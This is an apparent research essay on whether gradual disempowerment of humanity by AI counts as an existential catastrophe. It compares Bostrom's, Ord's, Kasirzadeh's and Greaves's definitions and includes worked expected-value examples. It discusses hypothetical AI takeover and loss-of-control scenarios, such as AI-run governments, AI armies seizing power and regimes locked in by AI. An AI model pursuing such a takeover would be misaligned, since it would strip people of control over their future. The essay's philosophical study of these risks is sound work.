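Neither of Bostrom's definitions excludes gradual disempowerment just because it might take decades or because people might never agree on when it happened. The 2002 definition refers to "an adverse outcome", and the 2013 definition to what a risk threatens to destroy. Both describe an end result, and neither requires it to arrive quickly or to be caused by a single event. Bostrom's examples support this reading, because both papers include a slow decline driven by competition.

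### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, named after T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a "relatively sudden disaster". In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity emerges, but it covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves so that the things we value "gradually but irrevocably" disappear, or survive to only "a minuscule degree" of what was achievable.

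Only bangs have to be sudden, and Bostrom did not apply even this condition strictly. His stated reason for leaving a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of bangs was that it seemed too unlikely, not that it was too slow. The 2013 class of human extinction has no condition about speed.

Bostrom discussed two kinds of whimper. In one, extraterrestrials conquer us, which would take a long time if our civilisation had spread across space. In the other, evolution erodes our potential or even our core values. His argument for the second resembles the one that Kulveit and colleagues made 23 years later.

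Humans evolve slowly because they reproduce slowly. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly wherever they had the resources, so a posthuman world could evolve much faster. Some of its inhabitants, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on unproductive activities. They would be at a disadvantage against competitors who put everything into growth. Humans evolved to play because play was useful, but the behaviour that spreads in future may not be anything we value now, and it may not involve consciousness.

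Bostrom then says that hobbyists can be outcompeted in a relative sense, if they own a shrinking share of the total, or in an absolute sense, if their possessions shrink until they die out. He expects only relative decline if someone can enforce property rights almost perfectly, which seems hard over cosmic distances. Otherwise he fears that the hobbyists will become extinct and that the result may be a whimper. Relative decline "may or may not qualify" as a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost.

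This is the closest either paper comes to a verdict on relative disempowerment, and it leaves the matter open. The comparison is also imperfect. Hobbyists do not have to be human, so a machine that composed music for pleasure would count as one. A whimper can begin only once a posthuman civilisation exists, while gradual disempowerment could begin with ordinary companies replacing ordinary workers. Bostrom offered the argument as a "suggestive narrative", not as a proof.

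Bostrom still considered this scenario relevant to present decisions, because near-term choices might start a process that nobody could stop later. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would lose out to societies that didn't. The only solution might be a singleton, meaning a world with one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. Bostrom's examples are a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence.

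### Ephemeral realisation

The 2013 classification has no separate class for gradual decline. Bostrom now classifies conquest by extraterrestrials under subsequent ruination, and destructive competition under ephemeral realisation, which he describes as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". The transition to technological maturity may be humanity's last and best chance to form a singleton. If it fails, several processes could degrade its potential. Bostrom lists war between major powers, a wasteful race to colonise space, and "undesirable forms of evolutionary and economic competition in a large ecology of machine intelligences".

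That last phrase comes very close to describing the economic part of gradual disempowerment. Bostrom gives the idea only one sentence, citing the economist Robin Hanson. The 2013 paper therefore shows that such an outcome belongs in the classification, but offers little argument that it is likely.

Ephemeral realisation also requires the mature civilisation to start out well. If people had already lost most of their influence by then, and the civilisation used its technology poorly from the start, the outcome would be unconsummated realisation instead. Both are forms of flawed realisation, so the same test applies.

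### Where the four cases fit

Which class each of the four cases could fall into depends mainly on whether humanity reaches technological maturity. All the entries below assume the outcome is permanent.

| Case | Humanity never reaches maturity | Humanity reaches maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence with control kept | Plateauing, but only if people give up further progress | Usually none, or unconsummated realisation if people choose badly |
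| Relative disempowerment | Plateauing | Unconsummated or ephemeral realisation, if most of the attainable value is lost |
| Absolute disempowerment | Plateauing, or extinction if no intelligent life survives | Unconsummated or ephemeral realisation, if most of the attainable value is lost |
| Collapse after AI failure | Unrecovered collapse, recurrent collapse or extinction | Ephemeral realisation or subsequent ruination |

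A society that depends on AI but keeps control does not, for that reason alone, fall into any of Bostrom's classes. Its people can still develop new technology and correct their mistakes, though they could also misuse their control. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for. We could still choose a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismally flawed. In that case the catastrophe would come from the choice, and dependence on AI would at most have made it easier to carry out.

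Relative disempowerment could count as plateauing if AI systems or their owners permanently blocked further progress. But Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid technological advance and growing output. Bostrom counts a civilisation of sufficiently powerful machines as technologically mature, so such an economy need not have stagnated. To call it an existential catastrophe, we would then have to judge how much value it produces.

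Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 note about a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He classified this as a shriek unless the superintelligence was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. His classification therefore depended on how advanced the machine was, as well as on people's lack of progress.

Whether a slow loss of control ends in flawed realisation depends partly on who benefits from the resulting economy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a future in which almost all economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose. If nobody benefits from the calculations, the civilisation is using its resources about as badly as Bostrom's society of machines without consciousness. If the AI systems have good lives, or people receive a small share of an enormous output,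 it is harder to call the outcome a flawed realisation.

Absolute disempowerment is easier to judge if we consider only its effect on people. It resembles Bostrom's undisputed example of a small population living miserably beside powerful technology, although here AI systems use the technology for other purposes. It might end with every human dead, but that might not count as human extinction in his classification, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life and the AI systems might qualify. In 2013 Bostrom classed the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines as flawed realisation, but in 2002 he had classed a superintelligence annihilating humankind as a bang, even though the superintelligence survives. The two papers therefore give no consistent rule for classifying human deaths that leave an AI civilisation behind.

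Collapse after AI failure is the only one of the four cases that easily fits permanent stagnation. The survivors have lost much of their technology, and if they never regain it, the case fits regardless of how good their lives are. Bostrom says that anyone predicting a permanent collapse must explain why people would not rebuild, and he does not suggest lost know-how as an explanation. If the society was already mature when it failed, the outcome would be subsequent ruination, or ephemeral realisation if the way it reached maturity had doomed it from the start.

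### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more simply as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the unrecoverable outcomes that people survive into collapse and dystopia. He then classifies dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, people want it but are mistaken about how much better things could have been.

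An outcome that competition produces and nobody chose fits the undesired type best, since no company or government can stop alone without falling behind. Absolute disempowerment that came about this way would clearly be undesired. If a few owners of AI systems had planned it and suppressed everyone else, it would be enforced. Bostrom's shrieks include a similar case, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and shapes the world according to its own values.

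Relative disempowerment is harder to place. It would be undesired if people disliked their loss of influence but couldn't reverse it. But they might be content, especially if AI-made culture had shaped their expectations. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias, which include a world that never recognises some important injustice and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling. A contented society without influence could be another example. The same society could move from undesired to desired without anyone regaining power if later generations stopped objecting.

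### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a single superintelligence that pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and takes control of every resource it needs. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

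Her argument for the accumulative route uses systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. Different AI systems cause local problems, such as a flood of false information or a loss of jobs. Each problem spreads through the parts of society connected to it and makes some of the others worse. Society becomes less able to correct itself, and a shock it could once have absorbed now causes failures in one part of society after another.

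Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, whose figures are not forecasts, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can break into household devices.

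An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust the information they receive, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Bostrom's classification would count such a collapse as unrecovered collapse if nobody ever rebuilt. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a reason to think a collapse might spread worldwide, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would last.

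Institutions stop working in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, which ends in collapse. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, institutions may work better than ever while serving people's interests less and less, and the process may end in prosperity. Backup power stations and stronger cyberdefences would therefore help against the perfect storm, but would do little to give people back their influence over an AI-run economy.

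Kasirzadeh associates the decisive view with Bostrom and Ord. This fits the superintelligence scenarios she discusses, but not Bostrom's whole classification, which allows for gradual decline under whimpers and ephemeral realisation. Her paper adds a detailed account of how many ordinary AI harms could combine into a collapse.

Later work sometimes mixes the two processes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, including the critical event at the end. But its worked example, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford to survive, comes from the literature on gradual disempowerment. The paper recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. Those measures could prevent absolute disempowerment without preventing relative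 disempowerment.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, uses "accumulative" for a wider group of risks that includes mass unemployment, enfeeblement and the lock-in of present values. It counts permanent disempowerment by advanced AI as existential. It separately describes "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and prosperous but have nothing meaningful left to do. A comfortable society that depends on AI could fall under the first category if its people have lost power, the second if they have lost purpose, or both.

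Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. depict societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, feedback only makes the problems worse. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it actually does, much as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing power might lead to political movements, restrictions on AI or serious conflict long before the process was complete. These might reverse the change or make it sudden. The objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it does not affect how Bostrom would classify one that did occur.

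### Does there have to be an event?

Even if Bostrom's definition allows for gradual decline, "catastrophe" may seem the wrong word for a process that no one can date. Ord appears to agree. Kasirzadeh quotes him as saying that he uses the word in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Read literally, this would exclude a loss of influence spread over thousands of decisions.

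Ord's own examples suggest a weaker requirement. Convergence Analysis points to his discussion of climate change, where the worst harm might come long after this century. Ord says the catastrophe could still happen this century if our actions all but locked in the later disaster, so he dates it by the point of no return rather than by when people suffer. He also compares humanity to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child may feel no immediate harm, but the decision could still ruin its prospects.

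Convergence Analysis concludes from such cases that an existential catastrophe can be slow and need not look catastrophic. It cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. But there could be a point of no return that people missed. Even if the chance of recovery shrank too gradually for there to be an exact point, the loss could still be complete by the end.

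The lack of an event does make a catastrophe harder to identify in practice. After a nuclear war, nobody would doubt that something terrible had happened, and people would argue about whether humanity could recover. With gradual disempowerment, they could also disagree about whether a serious loss had occurred at all. That makes it easier to miss a real catastrophe, but also easier to apply the word to any social change one dislikes. Without an event to point to, the judgment therefore depends more on whether the loss is drastic and permanent.

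Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why harms of this kind are hard to see. No striking moment draws attention to them, the effects of AI are difficult to separate from other influences, and researchers must decide which outcomes to measure and for how long. The paper mainly concerns harms from everyday AI use, such as weakened independent judgement, and does not claim that they are as severe as existential threats. It argues that a harm is not insignificant just because it is hard to see. This partly answers the doubt about the word "catastrophe", since some of that doubt may come from how hard the process is to notice.

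If the catastrophe occurs at the point of no return, it could happen while life is improving. In ephemeral realisation, humanity might lose its last chance to prevent destructive competition while first putting mature technology to good use. People living then would have little reason to think anything had gone wrong.

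## What does it mean to destroy a potential?

If an existential catastrophe can pass unnoticed while life is getting better, then on Bostrom's account people lose potential at that moment, rather than health, wealth or comfort. But Convergence Analysis doubts that he ever explicitly defines the word. The definition matters for a society that depends on AI, because its future may have become much less promising even though it could still turn out well.

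### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The definition needs no separate clause for extinction, since extinction also destroys that potential. Ord explains that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

The destruction doesn't have to be complete. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord includes a permanent collapse that still allows some minor kinds of flourishing, as well as cases where a remote chance of recovery remains. He deliberately keeps the threshold vague but says that the greater part of the potential must be gone, with very little left. Convergence Analysis would class smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", which may still be important. If dependence on AI permanently destroyed a third of humanity's potential, the loss would belong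 in that category.

Ord also chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Suppose the best future open to a society is as good as ever, but the society's chance of reaching it has fallen from one in two to one in a hundred. His short definition does not settle whether this society has lost its potential.

### Potential as a matter of degree

Five years before Ord's book, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) proposed a definition that does settle it. The paper begins with the example of a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly puts the catastrophe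 at the takeover.

They then changed the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to say that this takeover is not an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that "potential isn't binary". They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. "Value" stands for whatever we care about, and the probabilities are meant to be objective.

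On this definition, humanity can suffer two existential catastrophes under one regime. It loses most of its expected value when the regime takes over, and most of what is left if the chance of escape later disappears. If humanity escapes instead, the gain is called an "existential eucatastrophe". A society that lost control to AI systems and later regained it could therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe on this definition, but not on Bostrom's, which requires the loss to be permanent.

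Cotton-Barratt and Ord's new definition also compares the outlook after an event with the outlook before it. They point out that Bostrom's definition instead compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so merely failing to achieve something extremely good is already a catastrophe.

The two comparisons can give opposite verdicts on a comfortable society run by AI. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100, the best possible future is worth 10,000, and AI brings about a lasting society worth 120. By Bostrom's standard this looks like a flawed realisation, because it achieves only 1.2 per cent of what was possible, but it is a modest improvement on the expected value.

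Some people think such outcomes deserve attention even if they are not existential catastrophes. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* argues that a future can be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, relative to civilisation's potential, just because we never do most of the good we could have done. One of its examples is a future in which wild animals go on suffering. Based on a survey of quantitative predictions, the essay estimates that such futures are about as likely as existential catastrophes, but it suggests they are harder to prevent.

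### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential": the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and its expected value if humanity acts as well as it can.

If potential is the value of the best future still possible, it can fall but never rise, because a future that was once impossible cannot become possible later. Greaves compares this to skipping a party and so missing a lifelong relationship with someone you would have met there. But you might still meet that person some other way, and hardly anything else becomes strictly impossible either. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. We could exclude such remote possibilities, but we would need probabilities to decide which possibilities are realistic.

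For her second objection, which does not rely on exotic physics, Greaves imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that takes over the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, and there is only about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. The best possible future is still about as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost hardly any potential. Greaves thinks the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite that chance, so she rejects the reading.

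The same objection applies to the claim that a society run by AI hasn't lost its potential because people could always decide to take back control. Their ability to do so shows only that a better future is possible. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will, they are in much the same position as the people under the dictatorship.

If potential is expected value, the dictatorship destroys most of it, because a 99 per cent chance of a terrible future lowers the average. Greaves prefers this reading. Since it makes definitions based on potential equivalent to those based on expected value, she thinks it less confusing to drop "potential" from the official definition.

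Potential could also mean how well things would go on average if humanity followed the best possible course of action. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions this reading as a way to account for how difficult each future is to achieve. It has some appeal because it separates losing an opportunity from having one and wasting it. But Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes worry us because we don't expect humanity to act well. Humanity includes the dictators, and if they and everyone else did the best they could, the regime would end. So on this reading, humanity would still have its potential under a dictatorship that in fact never ends.

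This reading would also exclude much of gradual disempowerment. Competition drives companies and governments to hand work to AI, and the process would stop if they all stopped together. Humanity would keep its potential as long as everyone acting together could regain control, however unlikely they were to do so. By contrast, humanity would lose its potential at once if an army of AI systems seized power and no human effort could defeat it. If the concept is meant to pick out disasters that we should try hard to prevent, leaving out those that come from a failure to cooperate is a serious drawback, though someone might defend the distinction because failing to cooperate is not the same as being unable to.

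### A test with a threshold

Greaves ends up with a definition based on expected value: an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of what humanity's future is worth on average. She measures the fraction against what we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Without the condition of permanence, which she adds separately, the test is

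*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > α × (*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

*V* is the value of the future, *p* is the set of probabilities we start with, and *E*[*V*, *p*] is the expected value according to those probabilities. *C* is the event we are judging, and *X* is immediate extinction. *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>X</sub> are the probabilities supposing that *C* happens and that *X* happens, respectively. The left-hand side is the expected value that the event removes, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would remove. The event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of what extinction would.

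Greaves says that α could be 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague. Ord's requirement that "very little remains" suggests a figure closer to 90 per cent.

With extinction as the benchmark, we only have to say how much better or worse one future is than another, not what either is worth in absolute terms. But this benchmark assumes that extinction would be extremely bad. People who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may disagree, and they would need a different benchmark. Greaves notes that they might still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

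### Judging before or after the fact

We can judge an event ex post, by its outcome, or ex ante, by the prospects it left. On an ex post definition, an AI takeover that people reversed after ten years was not an existential catastrophe, however hopeless their situation had looked. Nobody living through the takeover could have been certain whether it was one.

An ex post definition also has odd consequences. Helping someone cross the road would count as an existential catastrophe if the small delay affected which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent tyranny a century later. We could avoid this by requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the Boxing Day tsunami. But Greaves points out that this requirement would also rule out the standard examples, because nearly all the value lost through early extinction lies in the future that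 never happens. It would rule out gradual disempowerment for the same reason, since a ministry could replace its last human adviser without harming anyone at the time. Greaves considers the ex post approach reasonable but prefers the ex ante one.

The ex ante approach can count bad news as a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that if any drastic fall in expected value is an existential catastrophe, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be one. Greaves gives another example, which she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow the regime within a lifetime. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. If everyone else found out, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, even though the discovery would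 make nothing worse in the long run because the catastrophe had already happened.

Greaves's solution depends on what we mean by supposing that an event happens. One method, called conditioning, is to treat the event as news and revise our beliefs about everything it is evidence for. The discovery is evidence that the regime is permanent, so conditioning on it lowers the expected value and wrongly counts the discovery as a catastrophe. The other method, counterfactual imaging, is to ask what the event would cause. Pushing down a barometer's needle would not cause a storm, even though a falling barometer is evidence of one. Similarly, discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so the discovery is not a catastrophe on Greaves's test. Learning that the universe is small is not a catastrophe on this test either. Greaves finds this verdict more natural, but she doesn't think the opposite verdict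 would lead us to spend resources badly.

Suppose the citizens of a prosperous country believe their votes still guide its AI-run government. Then a researcher proves that no election has affected policy for thirty years. The proof would be terrible news, but keeping it secret would not have saved anything. If there was a catastrophe, it happened when votes stopped having any effect. To reach this conclusion, we have to describe that earlier event fully, as a permanent loss of influence. If we describe it only as "the government adopted a new advisory system", the evidence people had at the time may give us no reason to expect a great loss.

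Once the loss is common knowledge, the citizens' probabilities already include it, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower their estimate of their prospects. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence available before it occurred. Otherwise, a society that knew about its loss could never count it as an existential catastrophe.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Let extinction be worth 0 and humanity's present outlook be worth 100. Control of society then passes to AI for good. With probability *p*, this leads to a future worth 120, and otherwise it leads to one worth 10. The outlook after the handover is

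120*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 110*p*

| Chance of the good future (*p*) | Outlook after the handover | Expected value lost | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 68% | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 76 | 24% | No | No |

If α is 50 per cent, the handover is an existential catastrophe whenever *p* is below about 0.36. If α is 90 per cent, the handover is never an existential catastrophe, because the loss must exceed 90 per cent of the value and even a certain bad future removes exactly 90 per cent. If the bad future were worth 9 instead of 10, a handover certain to lead to it would be an existential catastrophe. When *p* is above about 0.82, the handover improves the outlook.

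With *p* at 0.6, the handover is not an existential catastrophe ex ante under either threshold. But suppose the future would have been worth 100 without it. The handover then has a 40 per cent chance of destroying nine-tenths of that value, which would be an existential catastrophe ex post if α is 50 per cent. So a handover can carry an enormous existential risk in the ex post sense without being a catastrophe ex ante, because the good future makes up for much of the bad one in the average.

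The result also depends on how good the outlook was to begin with, which involves more than AI. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases had already reduced it to 20, a handover with *p* at 0.2 would raise it to 32. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the AI-run society and still disagree about whether creating it was a catastrophe, because one of them was more pessimistic about the alternative. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions as a drawback that this approach requires premises about the current expected value. It also suggests judging expected value by a fixed standard, such as what we would believe after thinking for six months, so that the answer does not depend on our first impressions.

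The figures of 120 and 10 already include a judgement about what makes a future good. If losing control is bad in itself, the prosperous future is worth less than it would be if people were still in charge.

The real future may not have an expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected sum of value is undefined. This can happen when extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are likely enough that the weighted average does not converge. Wilkinson uses this to argue against moral views that add up value impartially and rank options by expected value alone, since they would imply that no real option is ever better than another. If Wilkinson is right, we also could not say whether a handover to AI removed half of the expected value. Greaves's test would then need another way to compare uncertain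 futures. She allows for this, since she uses expected value mainly to make the discussion concrete.

### The problem of small steps

The handover in the example happens all at once. In gradual disempowerment, control passes to AI through many decisions, and each may be too small to meet the threshold.

Suppose that society takes twenty such steps, and each removes 6 per cent of the expected value that remains. If the expected value starts at 100, it falls to 94, then to about 88, and after twenty steps it is about 29 (100 × 0.94<sup>20</sup>), a loss of 71 per cent. But if we test each step separately with α at 50 per cent, none of them counts as an existential catastrophe.

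One solution is to judge the whole period. Greaves considers a version of her definition that makes this possible, because it compares two times instead of asking what a particular event brings about. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time *t*<sub>1</sub> and a later time *t*<sub>2</sub> if

*E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*1</sub>] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>*t*2</sub>] > α × (the expected value of humanity's future at *t*<sub>1</sub>)

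Here the probabilities are the objective chances at each time, and immediate extinction is again the zero point. If *t*<sub>1</sub> is before the first step and *t*<sub>2</sub> is after the last, the twenty steps together are an existential catastrophe when α is 50 per cent.

Greaves introduces this version for a different reason. It gives the right answer in the secret lock-in case, since the chance that a regime will last can be close to 1 even if nobody knows it. By "chance" she means the kind we use when we say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, or that John F. Kennedy used when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". She does not mean the probabilities of fundamental physics, which might all be 0 or 1. She leans towards probabilities based on evidence because it is unclear which theory should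 supply the chances she has in mind. This problem is especially serious for gradual disempowerment, because we have never observed an economy or a state that could do without people.

Judging a whole period also means choosing when it begins and ends. In the example, the first ten steps remove 46 per cent of the expected value, and the next ten remove 46 per cent of what is left. The twenty steps together are an existential catastrophe, though neither half is one by itself. If we started measuring again every ten steps, we would never find a catastrophe. It seems best to start before the first step, because we want to know how much of what people originally had is lost by the end.

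A long period will also contain changes unrelated to AI. Suppose a lasting peace between the nuclear powers added 50 points to the outlook during the same twenty steps. The outlook would end at 79 instead of 29, and comparing the two times would show no catastrophe, even though AI had done just as much harm. To isolate AI's effect, we would have to compare the twenty steps with what would have happened without them. Greaves's main test can do this if we treat all twenty steps as one event.

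The example also assumes that each step lowers expected value further. Expected value reflects what is likely to happen later, so a foreseeable decline lowers it as soon as the decline becomes foreseeable. If the first step made the other nineteen inevitable, expected value would drop from 100 to 29 immediately. With α at 50 per cent, that step alone would be an existential catastrophe, and the later steps would not lower expected value any further. Bostrom's warning about near-term choices, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, concerns a case like this.

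The losses arrive 6 per cent at a time only if people have a real chance to stop after each step and don't take it. The strength of the feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state therefore affects when the catastrophe happens. If the loops are strong, most of the expected value may disappear early, while people still appear to be in charge. If they are weak, there may be no decisive step, in which case only the process as a whole can be a catastrophe.

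The catastrophe can also be defined by where the process ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints" instead of a single scale of damage. One endpoint is permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose both their meaningful influence and the means of restoring it. The paper says that this need not begin with an acute disaster, so the number of steps makes no difference. But people could reach this endpoint without a large loss of value. If they permanently lost their influence in a future worth 120, Greaves's test would show no loss.

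We may not need a threshold to decide what to do. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve showing how much value there is at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of changing one into the other. If a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control both end on the same low curve, their values differ only while the slow loss is still under way. A difference that lasts a century or two would be very small over a future of millions of years.

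## If people live well but no longer decide, what has been lost?

If people permanently lost their influence but the future was still worth as much as before, the loss would not be a catastrophe by Greaves's test. The result depends on how much the influence itself was worth, which is hardest to judge when nothing else has gone wrong.

In the most comfortable form of relative disempowerment, everyone is healthy, safe and rich by today's standards, but AI systems run the economy and the state, and elections change almost nothing. Anyone who calls this an existential catastrophe has to explain what is missing.

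### The use of resources

Kulveit and colleagues answer that humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards its chosen ends, so they see an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never falls below today's level. A much larger economy could do more than maintain that level. People might have used the extra wealth to cure every disease or settle other planets. If it goes into calculations that serve no human purpose instead, they lose those opportunities, even though nobody is poorer than before.

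Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks people would lose nearly everything in this way. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that AI systems that cared even slightly about people would probably keep them alive and comfortable, because doing so would take very few resources. But people would get only a tiny part of the about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. Since the amount of matter a mind has limits how much computing it can do, people could also never become the equals of the AI systems in charge. In *Levels of Doom* (2025), he says that in a good future, people who wanted to become far more capable could do so with no fixed limit, and that being allowed to grow only into "purely ornamental roles" would not be enough.

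Nesov objects to humanity having only a tiny share of resources, not to being governed by superintelligence. He assumes superintelligence will govern any lasting human future, even if people fully succeed in making AI share their interests. The comfortable society he describes would be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense if value grows roughly in line with resources and AI systems do little of value with the resources humans don't have. The second condition depends partly on whether AI systems can count as humanity's heirs. Someone who cares only about how well people live on Earth might see no great loss.

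### Keeping the ability to choose

Bostrom gives a reason to keep control of the future even if we don't yet know what we should do with it. Our present understanding of value may be confused, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best ends. He therefore sees great "option value" in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. Suppose two ways of developing civilisation look equally promising today, but one will turn out far better. People who commit to one now have an even chance of picking the worse one, while people who can learn more and switch will probably end up with the better one.

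Bostrom wants humanity to gain much better knowledge, judgement and coordination, and far more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. The comfortable AI-run society has the technology and resources, and may have the coordination. It is less clear that anyone in it has sound judgement about what is worth doing. People's values may also have changed for the worse if AI systems have made most of their culture.

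*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as its collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine which future it inhabits. "Reset" matters because a society might have chosen its direction freely and still be unable to change it. The paper also says that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. A sceptic might therefore say that nobody is in control today either, and Nesov notes that many people already feel both disempowered and fine. But today's goals come from human beings, who can change their minds and persuade others. If AI systems did most of the interacting, people could all change their minds and the direction might still stay the same.

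Bostrom's option-value argument is a strong objection to drifting into relative disempowerment, but a much weaker one to deliberately handing control to something that makes better decisions than we do. He hopes that humanity will one day be very powerful and inclined to use its power wisely, but his "humanity" can include successors that are not *Homo sapiens*. A wise AI system that kept learning about value and changed course when it found a mistake could therefore preserve the ability he cares about. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, competition drives companies and states, and no wise system need be in charge.

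Bostrom's wish-granting genie also supports caution about handing over control. Doing so permanently is like making a wish that might turn out badly even though everyone agreed on it. But the example also shows that control is not enough, since the people who make the fatal wish are fully in control but lack the knowledge to choose well.

Bostrom also gives little weight to comfort in the period just after technological maturity, because almost all of the future's value lies later. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could burn less fuel and hover for longer, but it would eventually crash, so it should burn enough to escape the Earth's gravity. A pleasant and stable society might also be a poor place to stop. The comparison could justify relying heavily on AI for a time if that led somewhere better.

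### Humanity's future as a shared project

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, gives a reason to care about the loss that has little to do with total welfare. He sees the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, shared across generations. It includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and our interest in the lives of our children and grandchildren. Adams thinks that the shape of human history matters, including how people came to live as they do, and that we owe the project some loyalty. Bostrom comments that an existential catastrophe would end the project or drastically limit how far it could develop.

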